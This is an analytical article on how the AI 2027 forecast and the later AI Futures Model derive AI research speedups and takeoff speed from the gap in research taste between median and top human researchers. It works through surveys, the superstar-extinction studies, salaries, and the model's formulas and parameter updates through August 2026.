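Lutz Prechelt (1999) criticized this number in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman Legend Is Misleading*. The ratio mixes people who worked online with people who worked offline, so part of the difference comes from their working conditions. It also compares the slowest programmer with the fastest, so it depends on a single very slow person and on how many people took part. Prechelt gathered working times from a large number of controlled experiments and found that the median of the slowest quarter was rarely more than four times the median of the fastest quarter.

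The forecasts compare the best with the median, which neither number does, but Prechelt's can be converted. The medians of the slowest and fastest quarters are the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which are 2.3 SDs apart on a bell curve. If working times are lognormal, a fourfold difference across those 2.3 SDs is a factor of 1.83 per SD. The best programmer in 1,000 would then work about 6.4 times as fast as the median. If the ratio between the quarters is 2 to 1, the best would be about 2.5 times as fast.

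This range of 2.5 to 6.4 is much closer to the survey answers than the paper counts are. But it is extrapolated from small groups to one person in a thousand, and part of the spread in any single experiment is luck, since a programmer who misreads one instruction can lose an afternoon. Speed on a set exercise also doesn't measure whether the program was worth writing. The survey answers imply a factor of only about 1.9 for everything except taste, which is below the entire range. A lower figure makes sense if the company hires only good engineers and everyone has to wait for experiments.

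### What happens when a star scientist dies

Counts of a person's own work leave out what that person does for others. Comparing a star's collaborators with other people would not reveal this contribution either, because stars can choose able collaborators. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. It followed about 5,000 of their co-authors and compared them with co-authors of similar stars who had not died.

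After the star's death, collaborators' quality-weighted publication rates fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The loss was greater for collaborators who worked on similar topics to the star, while having worked in the same place mattered less. This suggests that the collaborators lost a source of ideas and not just a useful contact nearby, so the finding is probably the closest this literature comes to measuring what one person's judgement is worth to colleagues.

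When a star dies, each collaborator's output falls by only 5 to 8 per cent, but a star has about 45 collaborators. The total loss is roughly the output of two to four average collaborators, not counting the star's own papers. A star's value to others can therefore be of the same order as the severalfold gaps in the surveys. The total is not a median-to-top ratio, however, because the collaborators were often accomplished scientists themselves and an ordinary scientist's death would presumably reduce colleagues' output too.

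A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at whole fields after the death of a star scientist. The star's collaborators published less in the field, as in the earlier study, but scientists who had never worked with the star published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders drew on different earlier work and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star while that person was alive.

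A star researcher can therefore make a circle of colleagues more productive while keeping other ideas out. An AI company could face the same trade-off if one person's taste decided which experiments got compute. Projects would fail less often, but nobody would try the methods that person wrongly dismissed. A survey question about making everyone as good as the best does not capture this loss, because respondents can imagine a thousand excellent researchers who disagree with one another.

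### What pay can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite salaries as one reason to think the gap between median and top researchers is large. Epoch AI roughly estimates that annual pay runs from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a superstar at a leading AI company. Superstars earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars.

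Epoch AI argues that pay would differ greatly even if ability hardly did. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the *superstar effect*. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and several slightly weaker people can't replace the best one. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, or just over 1 per cent, and got far more than 1 per cent more attention than the runner-up. At the 90th percentile, American actors, who reach large audiences, earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, while truck drivers, who serve one customer at a time, earn only 1.4 times theirs.

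AI research meets both conditions. An improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses it, close to a billion people in the case of ChatGPT, and more researchers are a poor substitute for better judgement when compute is scarce. A researcher who is twice as good as the median could therefore earn many times as much.

Other things also push top pay up. Companies that think they are in a race for an enormous prize will pay a great deal for a small improvement in their chances. A researcher who moves from a competitor knows which expensive experiments failed there, and a company may pay for that knowledge regardless of the person's talent. Many top researchers also manage teams, so their pay is partly for management.

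The relation between pay and output has also varied greatly between periods and employers. In the laboratories Shockley studied in the 1950s, a scientist had to raise output by 30 to 50 per cent to win a 10 per cent raise. If the same relation held at AI companies, a researcher paid ten times as much as another would have to produce more than 500 times as much, which is absurd. At AI companies, pay may instead rise proportionally much more than output. Forecasters therefore cannot infer a productivity ratio from salaries.

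Higher pay for top researchers shows that employers think the difference in quality is worth the extra money. As Epoch AI acknowledges, though, companies could be misjudging how much researcher quality matters.

### How hiring narrows the range

The forecasts compare people inside one company, and companies choose whom to hire. Suppose a company could measure skill perfectly and hired 1,000 people at random from those at least 1 SD above the median of the field. The company's median employee would be only 0.41 SDs above the hiring bar, because people become scarcer quickly as skill rises. The best employee would be about 2.2 SDs above the company's median, more than five times the distance between that median and the bar.

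If each SD multiplied output by 1.5, the best employee would produce 4.3 times as much as the median person in the field, but only 2.4 times as much as the median colleague. The weakest employee would produce about 15 per cent less than the median employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland see a similar pattern in salaries, where the gap between the lowest and the median seems much smaller than the gap between the median and the highest. They left this out of their forecast for lack of time. In practice, the lower half of employees probably varies more than in this example, because interviews and publication records measure skill badly and some hires are mistakes.

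Ratios from whole professions, such as Lotka's, will therefore overstate the gap inside a company. Estimating the gap across the field from the gap inside a company is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. The guess is hard to reconcile with their survey. Redwood Research places a leading company's best researchers about 3 SDs above its median. If a taste ratio of 3.25 covers that distance, each SD multiplies taste by 1.48.

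If each SD multiplies taste by 1.48, the company's median researcher would have to be 2.8 SDs above the global median to have 3 times its taste. That would place them among roughly the top 5,000 people in a profession of two million, which is possible for companies that hire from the whole world, though Redwood Research guessed 1.5 SDs. Ten times the taste would need almost 6 SDs, or about one person in 400 million, and no company could hire enough such people for its median researcher to be one of them. So either the upper end of the guess is too high, or taste varies far more across the field than the surveys suggest it does within a company.

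### One star or a whole company of them

The survey's two imaginary companies differ greatly from any real one, whose staff already includes its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a real company is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Replacing its present staff with people as good as its best would then speed research up by the square root of 6.25, or 2.5 times. Their 90 per cent interval is 1.25 to 5 times.

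The halfway assumption implies that the best researchers already have much more influence than their numbers would give them. Suppose instead that a company's research ability were the average of its researchers' abilities. If those abilities were lognormally distributed and the best researcher in 1,000 were 6.25 times as good as the median, the average would be only 1.2 times the median, because few researchers are near the top. A staff made up entirely of the best would then do research 5.2 times as fast, twice the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland use. Their lower number is more plausible if senior researchers choose which experiments get compute and junior ones carry them out, since a few people's taste then already shapes most of the work.

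Hiring one more star adds less than raising everyone to that level. Epoch AI points out that a company with many superstars may gain little from another, who would probably have many of the same ideas. Under simple averaging, one extra person of the highest ability would raise the research output of a company of 1,000 by about 0.4 per cent. Even that gain could justify extreme pay. News reports put some of Meta's offers to OpenAI researchers at $100 million. If such an offer covered one year's work, it would pay for itself at any company that valued a year of its research at $24 billion or more.

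## How did AI 2027 turn a better workforce into a speedup?

The 2.5-fold gain from raising a whole staff to the level of its best researcher is one factor in a longer calculation. For their April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra compute, then sped that work up by a progress multiplier for each milestone.

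| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans alone | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

The multiplier rises steadily between milestones. On the way from SAR to SIAR, the company gets through 19 years of human-paced research while its multiplier climbs from 25 to 250. This would take nine months at a constant 25, but the rising multiplier shortens it to about three and a half.

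The 19-year figure depends on the gap between a company's median researcher and its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will match the median researcher after about ten years of research effort at the 2025 pace, and the best researcher after five more. Total effort therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 to 15 years. The gap between the best researcher and an SIAR is twice as large on a log scale, so effort has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34 years, which adds 19 years. If going from median to best took ten years instead of five, going from best to SIAR would take 60.

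### The superhuman coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder (SC) to speed up coding a hundredfold. That figure combines the thirtyfold speed in the milestone's definition with the gains from having extra copies and from every copy being as good as the best coder. Because experiments are still the bottleneck, most of the benefit has to come from using the chips better.

The largest gain AI 2027 forecasts comes from moving compute between projects. Suppose a company gives its most important team 20 per cent of its experiment compute. Giving that team all of it today would speed the team up only about 1.5 times, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends, so the team could go nearly five times as fast. An SC also lets a company redesign experiments to run at a smaller scale, check each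 one for bugs before it starts, and monitor it so that it can be stopped early. Experiments can also become more elaborate and test several things at once.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each gain and multiplied them. They later made a similar list for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose gains come on top of those from the SC:

| Source of speedup | SC | Further gain from SAR |
|---|---|---|
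| Moving compute between projects | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Fewer bugs and less wasted compute | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| More elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better taste from more thinking | – | 2 to 8 |
| Better taste from better researchers | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined | 5.8 | about 83 |

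AI 2027 lowered its speedup estimate for the superhuman coder (SC) from 5.8 to 5. An SC would probably also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would support a higher number, but thinking and planning might slow research down sooner than expected. Another concern was that the same method gave an implausible answer for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

### The superhuman AI researcher: 25

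In the scenario, the fictional leading company OpenBrain has computing power equal to about ten million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. Five per cent of it would run 200,000 copies of an SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland count these as 50,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, which is equivalent in working hours to 1.5 million top researchers. They made three estimates of how much faster progress would go.

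Multiplying the list in the table by the SC's 5 gives 417, with a 90 per cent interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this estimate aside because it "feels too high" and because they trusted their two survey-based estimates more.

They don't say where the list goes wrong, but overlap between the factors is a likely cause. Suppose half of a company's experiments are useless. Better debugging might prevent all of that waste, and so might early stopping. Either one would double the useful output, and doing both would still only double it, but multiplying the two gains gives a factor of four. The five researchers Forethought interviewed overshot in the same way. Their component estimates multiplied to 14, while their direct answers were about 5. If the SC's list is too high by the same proportion, an SC would speed up progress only about 2 times, not 5.

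The estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland explain most fully has four steps and starts from a company whose employees all work 30 times as fast. The chips run no faster than before, so each employee has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. To estimate how much this would slow research, they used two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median respondent thought that ten times the compute would make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. A Slack poll of AI safety researchers also asked about having a tenth of the compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times the present speed. That median comes from six numbers, two of them from one person who answered separately for theoretical and empirical work.

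Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the poll's 0.6 to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading companies need more compute than the people in the poll. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 0.22. By their estimate, staff who work 30 times as fast therefore make about 7 times the progress (30 × 0.22).

The figure of 7 is sensitive to the poll answer. It would be 14 with the unadjusted answer of 0.6 and less than 3 with the lowest answer, 0.2. The footnote also contains a small error, since its formula, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), equals 0.26 rather than 0.22, which raises the figure to nearly 8. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour speed gives 6.5, so 7 is at least in line with another forecaster's judgement.

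The extrapolation could be too generous. In the Slack poll, ten times the compute made research only 1.18 times as fast, while a tenth of the compute slowed it to 0.6 times its original speed. Compute therefore seems to matter more as it becomes scarcer, and a simple power law would understate the loss with a thirtieth of the compute. But AI systems don't sleep, so in calendar time they would be more than 30 times as fast as people. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo would keep it at 7, partly because the polls asked about a tenfold change and he doesn't want to extrapolate further from them.

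The next step adds 30 times as many workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what the extra workers could do and estimated a further factor of 3, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6. The workers could put far more thought into each experiment and its results, and they could take on theory and other work that needs few chips. This brings the running total to 21.

AI 2027 then assumes every worker becomes as good as the company's best. The halfway assumption puts this gain at a factor of 2.5, the square root of the survey's 6.25, which raises the total to about 52.

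Finally, SARs are mostly copies of one another, and Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the lack of diversity multiplies progress by between 0.25 and 0.95, though the lower end is 0.28 elsewhere. The midpoint on a log scale is about 0.49, which reduces 52 to 26. The 90 per cent interval for the whole chain runs from 8 to 139. The penalty cancels most of the gain from better researchers, so the two steps together multiply progress by only about 1.2.

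The remaining estimate starts from interviews in which Forethought asked researchers about a company with 30 fast copies of every employee, each only as able as the original. For the shortest period each researcher considered, they thought AI progress would be 1.5, 3.3, 20, 10 and 3 times as fast. The geometric mean is 5, or 3.5 without the answer of 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the 5 because about half of recent progress came from bigger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. They also multiplied by 2.5 because SARs match the best employee, and got 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

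AI 2027 reports surprise that the chain and the interviews converged, and settles on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for better researchers, so their agreement can't confirm that value. Before that factor, the chain gives 21 and the interviews give 10 for nearly the same workforce. The gap closes because only the chain has a diversity penalty. Applying the penalty to both would give 26 and 12, and leaving it out of both would give 52 and 25.

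Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speedup from fully automated AI research at 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 is within that range but near its upper end.

### Beyond the best human: 250 and 2,000

For the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland used the survey's answer for research taste alone, 3.25, because they reasoned that engineering would no longer limit progress once AI had passed the best researchers. An SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above an SAR, so they multiplied 25 by 3.25 twice and rounded the result, 264, to 250.

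The SIAR's multiplier depends on the square of the full ratio. The ratio is not halved on a log scale here, because an SAR workforce has no weaker members left to improve. The multiplier would have been 100 if the eight respondents had put the gap in taste at 2, and almost 1,000 if the calculation had used the 6.25 that covers engineering as well.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the jump from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is about 1.25 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. If a jump the size of the earlier one raises productivity tenfold, an ASI would be about 18 times as productive as an SIAR, for a multiplier of about 4,400. They expected diminishing returns to research, so they reduced the 18 to 8, which gave a multiplier of 2,000. In the scenario the multiplier eventually reaches a million, but they put little effort into estimating where it would level off, since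 the story would be much the same if it stopped at a thousand.

### Changing the human in the calculation

The chain for the SAR has a separate step for quality, so it is easy to rerun with a different human benchmark. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not do this. The last two columns below change only the quality step and keep all their other numbers:

| Step | Best researcher (their forecast) | Average quality of present staff | Median researcher |
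|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times the speed | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 30 times the workers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Quality compared with present staff | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Progress multiplier | 26 | 10 | 4 |

The 0.4 follows from the halfway assumption. If a real company is 2.5 times as productive as one made up of median researchers, replacing its staff with median copies reduces its output to 0.4 times what it was.

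Changing the benchmark from the best researcher to the median one divides the multiplier by 6.25, the full factor estimated in the survey. Speed and numbers can't make up the difference because the calculation already includes them in full. A workforce of median researchers, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff, would speed up progress by a factor of only 4, less than the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to an SC.

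It seems odd that AI able to do a median researcher's whole job gives a speedup of only 4, when an SC, which can only code, gives 5. This is partly because the two figures come from different methods, and 5 might be too high. The comparison also understates the value of the median copies, because an SC works under human scientists, including the company's best, while the chain replaces the entire staff. A real company would keep its best scientists to choose the experiments and use the median copies for everything else, so it would do better than 4.

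The 10 in the middle column is probably too low for a different reason. If a company copied each of its employees instead of one average person, the copies would differ from one another as much as the staff do now. The diversity penalty would then mostly disappear, and the multiplier would be about 21. That is close to the 25 Kokotajlo and Lifland give for identical copies of the best researcher, even though these would be varied copies of today's researchers.

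These differences also affect the forecast's dates. Its simulation uses fixed multipliers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list the lack of uncertainty in them as a limitation. If an SIAR's multiplier is always ten times an SAR's, the 19 human years from SAR to SIAR would take about 11 months with an SAR multiplier of 8, the low end of the chain's interval. With a multiplier of 139, the high end, they would take less than three weeks.

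### What changed in December 2025

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to settle the question by extrapolation. Lifland has since told AXRP that the forecast influenced how far apart the milestones are in the *AI 2027* story but otherwise mainly explained its authors' reasoning.

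The AI Futures Project published its new model in the same month. The older forecast accounted for compute only through guessed multipliers and held the supply of chips constant. The new model treats experiment compute as a separate input and lets the supply grow. Its SAR no longer needs the extra speed and numbers, so the first two steps of the chain have no direct counterpart in the new model.

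The new timelines model also gives AI a smaller research speedup on the way to the SC than the older one did. In the older model, an AI halfway to the SC had half of the SC's speedup on a log scale, which is about 2.2x for an SC speedup of 5x. About half of the reduction comes from correcting a bug. Together with an allowance for research getting harder, the smaller speedups delayed the forecast arrival of the SC by about two years.

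In the older forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier after full automation took about 0.7 times as long as the last, even without new chips. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last if better research taste is the only source of improvement, though the doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of its simulations. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the range of human ability on other measures.

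The revision kept the ratio between top and median researchers, and the SIAR still depends on it. Many of the parameters are still guesses. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of the ratio for taste from 3.7 to 4, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the *AI 2027* scenario began. The same update slowed the forecast takeoff somewhat, because the model now simulates the training run a company needs before better software makes its leading AI more capable.

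## How does a research-taste score in standard deviations work?

The median-to-top ratio of 3.7 for taste is part of a scale that the AI Futures Model uses for both human and AI researchers. Each researcher's position on the scale is measured in SDs above or below the company's median researcher, and a formula converts that position into a multiple of the median researcher's taste. The model uses this multiple directly to calculate the speed of research. The assumed gap between median and top researchers therefore affects how fast AI improves once it has taken over coding, and can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

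### From standard deviations to taste

The median researcher has a taste of 1. The best researcher, whom the model places at the 99.9th percentile, or about 3.1 SDs above the median, has a taste of 3.7. Because the model treats taste as lognormal, every SD multiplies it by the same factor, which works out at about 1.53. For a researcher *z* SDs above the median:

taste = 1.53^*z*

A researcher with twice the taste makes twice as much progress from the same experiments. Someone 1 SD above the median has 1.53 times the median taste, someone 2 SDs above has 2.3 times, and someone 1 SD below has about two thirds.

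An AI system's position on the scale depends on its *effective compute*, which is its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of SDs, which multiplies the AI's taste by the same factor. A parameter called the taste slope sets the size of this gain. The AI Futures Project estimated the slope from AI's progress on other measures.

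With the median settings of December 2025, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.35 SDs and multiplies taste by about 1.8. Going from the median researcher to the best one takes a roughly 200-fold increase in effective compute. In the discussion below *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model*, one of the model's authors put the increase between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 10,000-fold. On a log scale, the range from median to best is a little over half of that increase.

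The same formula applies beyond the best human. An SIAR is about 9.3 SDs above the median, three times as far as the best researcher, so its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times the median.

### What an AI of a given taste adds to a company

In the model, an AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all positions, including those the AI fills. Kwa, who discussed the model with its authors and posted a summary, notes that this average rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers. The table shows the results for a company whose researchers' taste follows the model's distribution exactly.

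| AI's position | AI's taste | Researchers replaced | Company's average taste | Gain over a company without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0% | 1.09 | – |
| 1 SD below the median | 0.65 | 16% | 1.11 | 1.02 times |
| Median | 1 | 50% | 1.23 | 1.12 times |
| 1 SD above | 1.53 | 84% | 1.59 | 1.46 times |
| 2 SDs above | 2.3 | 98% | 2.34 | 2.1 times |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 99.9% | 3.7 | 3.4 times |
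| SIAR | 51 | All | 51 | 46 times |

The average without AI is above 1 because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. An AI at the median raises average taste by only 12 per cent, because it improves on just the lower half of the staff, and by modest amounts. An AI that matches the best researcher multiplies the average by 3.4.

Changing the human benchmark from the best researcher to the median one therefore divides the gain from taste by about 3. In the *AI 2027* calculation, the same change divided the whole progress multiplier by 6.25. That factor is larger partly because it covered engineering as well as taste. The rest of the difference arises because the company in the AI Futures Model keeps every researcher who is better than the AI, whereas the older calculation replaced everyone.

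Average taste then multiplies *experiment throughput*, the amount of useful experimental work a company gets through:

research effort = average taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on coding labour, with a discount for coders who work in parallel, and on experiment compute. The two are hard to substitute for each other, so there is a ceiling on how much even unlimited coding labour can speed up research. The estimate of that ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 201 times.

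Extra chips have diminishing returns too. Throughput grows at most in proportion to experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, so ten times the chips give no more than 4.5 times the throughput. Matching the 3.4-fold gain from an AI with the best researcher's taste would take at least 6.5 times the experiment compute. Taste is the only input in the model that can keep rising without more chips.

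### Whether an average is the right way to combine taste

Kwa doubts that the average describes how companies work. Under this rule, the best three researchers in a thousand account for only about 1 per cent of a company's taste. He thinks they account for more, because they can set research directions that everyone else follows.

One author replied that the smallest fix would be to replace the average with another way of combining individual taste, which they had meant to do but had run out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls, which would make the model much more complicated. The author added that the model leaves out any benefit from humans and AIs having complementary judgement.

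The size of the error depends on how much influence the best researchers have. Suppose the best researcher's judgement directs half of a company's experiments and the average rule holds for the other half. The company's taste without AI is then about 2.4 instead of 1.09. A median AI raises it by about 3 per cent instead of 12, and an AI as good as the best researcher, with a taste of 3.7, multiplies it by 1.5 instead of 3.4. Under the halfway assumption from *AI 2027*, the same AI multiplies the company's taste by 1.9.

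If Kwa is right, the model overstates what AI contributes through taste before it reaches the level of the best human researcher, and full automation of AI research would come later than the model predicts. The error doesn't affect the next stage, when AI is better than every human researcher, because every position in the company then has the same taste and it no longer matters how the model combines them.

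### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better taste produces better software, and better software produces AI with better taste. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly research gets harder. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an early statement of the idea, starts with an automated researcher at the level of a top human expert and supposes that it does enough AI research to double its own taste twice. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, and nothing else changes, the doublings will come faster and faster. The paper also describes where this might lead: a researcher with such good taste that it needs hardly any new experiments, because it can infer the results from old ones.

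The AI Futures Project calls this a *taste-only singularity*. Its version assumes that after full automation only taste improves, with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The speedup from AI is how much faster research goes than human researchers would have managed at the same point. A taste-only singularity occurs if each doubling of that speedup takes less time than the last.

Whether software growth speeds up or slows down depends on *m*, the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute (median 0.248), and *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find (median 0.315). When software becomes twice as efficient, AI taste improves by a factor of 2^0.248, or 19 per cent, but keeping software growing at the same rate takes 2^0.315 times as much research effort, or 24 per cent more. Because taste improves by less than the required effort, the growth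 rate drops by about 4.5 per cent with each doubling of software efficiency.

To get from there to the ratio between successive doublings, let *S* be the efficiency of the software. In the model:

growth rate of *S* ∝ taste ÷ *S*^*β*

The number of chips is fixed, so effective compute grows only as fast as *S* does, and taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *S*^(*m* − *β*). For the speedup to double, taste has to double, which requires *S* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*m*). With *m* at 0.248, that is about four doublings of software efficiency. Over that stretch, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^((*m* − *β*)/*m*). The next doubling of the speedup covers an equal stretch at the new rate, so its length compared with the one before is:

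*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

When *β* and *m* are equal, *b* is 1 and every doubling takes the same time. When *m* is larger, *b* is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the last and there is a singularity. The median values give a *b* of 2^0.27, or about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20 per cent longer than the last.

Small differences in *b* compound. Ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times faster, take about 27 times as long as the first doubling if *b* is 1.2, but 3.2 times as long if *b* is 0.7, as in the *AI 2027* forecast. The formula cannot give a *b* below 0.5, however large *m* becomes, and the AI Futures Project lists this as a limitation. Even at 0.5, an endless series of doublings would take only twice as long as the first, so the formula still permits extremely fast takeoffs.

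The simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of them, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. Early takeoffs also tend to be fast. Of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 per cent have a *b* below the *AI 2027* value. This is partly due to an assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding will also tend to improve quickly at taste.

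Progress can be rapid without a taste-only singularity, since a real company would keep buying chips and improving its coding agents. With Lifland's settings, the model's median time from an Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence is five years, according to Kwa's summary. In December 2025, Lifland's overall estimate was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland said his was shorter mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

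### How much depends on the 3.7

The gap between median and top researchers affects the singularity condition through *m*. The taste slope gives AI progress in SDs, and the top-to-median ratio determines how much each SD is worth, so a larger ratio raises *m* if the slope stays the same. The table changes only this ratio and keeps the other median values from December 2025.

| Median-to-top ratio | Taste gained per SD | SIAR's taste, in medians | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
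|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 times | 8 | 2.6 |
| 3.25 | 1.46 times | 34 | 1.33 |
| 3.7 | 1.53 times | 51 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.57 times | 64 | 1.15 |
| 5.3 | 1.72 times | 149 | 1.00 |
| 6.25 | 1.81 times | 244 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.1 times | 1,000 | 0.82 |

At ratios above about 5.3, better taste alone would make each doubling take less time than the last. At 3.25, the answer from the *AI 2027* survey, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. The survey was too small to settle whether the true ratio is above or below 5.3.

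The result also depends on whom respondents had in mind as the best researcher. The model assumes the best is one in a thousand. If respondents were thinking of the best of a hundred colleagues, who is about 2.3 SDs above the median, the same factor of 3.7 would be spread over fewer SDs, and each SD would multiply taste by 1.75. Each doubling would then take about 3 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 20 per cent more.

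But the ratio can't explain the difference from *AI 2027*. Bringing *b* down to 0.7 with everything else at its December value would require the best researcher to have about 28 times the taste of the median one, far above the survey answers. The AI Futures Project also attributes most of the change to the slope.

The spread among human researchers affects the singularity condition only because the forecasters measure AI's progress in human SDs. If someone could directly measure how much more an AI learns from each experiment after every doubling of effective compute, they would have *m* without knowing the spread. The ratio would still determine where SAR and SIAR lie on the scale, but it would no longer affect whether progress accelerates.

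Forethought's forecast of a software intelligence explosion instead converts improvements in AI into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this unit much less natural than taste, because it expects any such explosion to come mainly from better taste. Kwa found the number of parameters in the AI Futures Model overwhelming, since he had to trust whoever had estimated them. The AI Futures Project pointed him to an analysis of which ones matter most. By his reading, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is very sensitive to the slope, and the median-to-top ratio is among the other parameters that could lengthen it to more than six and a half years. METR gives a similar reason for its simpler model, arguing that complicated models can be more accurate but overfit more easily and are more sensitive to their assumptions.

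### Beyond the best human

Kwa's other main objection concerns the top of the scale. He wrote that he had no idea whether a researcher 9 SDs above the median would really have ideas 50 times better. The model's developers replied that the model sets an upper limit on taste, so in practice taste rises more slowly than the simple formula implies. They also said the formula is a good approximation around the human range, and cited their survey of 12 people for that range.

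This answers only part of the objection, because the survey did not go beyond the best human. The calculation of *b* also ignores the upper limit. The AI Futures Project says limits usually make little difference to the takeoff before superintelligence, though they slow it somewhat.

If the curve flattened beyond the best human, so that each further SD multiplied taste by 1.2 instead of 1.53, an SIAR would have about 11 times the median taste instead of 51. Each doubling of the speedup would then take almost four times as long as the one before. The curve could also get steeper, if an AI that could keep every past experiment in mind drew conclusions that no person could. There is no direct evidence either way, so using the same multiplier for every SD is only a default assumption.

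Another reader of *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* objected to treating taste as a general ability. On this view, taste is a learned sense of which experiments are likely to be informative, and people acquire it only from the results of their own or others' experiments. It also goes out of date, because as models and datasets grow, researchers' past experience applies less and less, until they are back to trial and error. Reading every textbook would give an AI a good start but would not keep its taste current.

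If this is right, taste depends on how many experiments a company can run, and therefore on its chips, which makes a taste-only singularity harder to achieve. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency moves the research frontier so far that the AI loses 5 per cent of its total taste. In the median case, the net gain in taste would fall from 19 per cent to about 13, and each doubling of the speedup would take about 75 per cent longer than the last. But *β* may already include some of this loss. Human researchers' taste has been going out of date all along, so past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would already reflect this, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

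The same view also suggests an advantage for AI, because copies of an AI could learn from every experiment in the company, while a human researcher learns mostly from those of one team. Coding agents that let people run more experiments should also help human taste improve faster, an effect the model leaves out.

### What changed in 2026

The changes Kokotajlo listed in his April 2026 update to the forecasts concerned coding and time horizons. The taste settings changed in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, another of the model's authors, explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had persuaded them that AI's taste was improving faster than they had thought. Lifland raised his median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and raised the ratio to 4. Halstead, publishing his own settings for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35, partly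 because of the same evaluation. Kokotajlo kept his 3 and 4 because his slope was already higher than the others'.

These seemingly small adjustments put the three forecasters on different sides of the line. The last column below combines each forecaster's slope and ratio with the December median for *β*. It is only a rough guide, because the forecasters may not agree on *β* and their simulations vary all the parameters at once.

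| Forecaster | Taste slope | Median-to-top ratio | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

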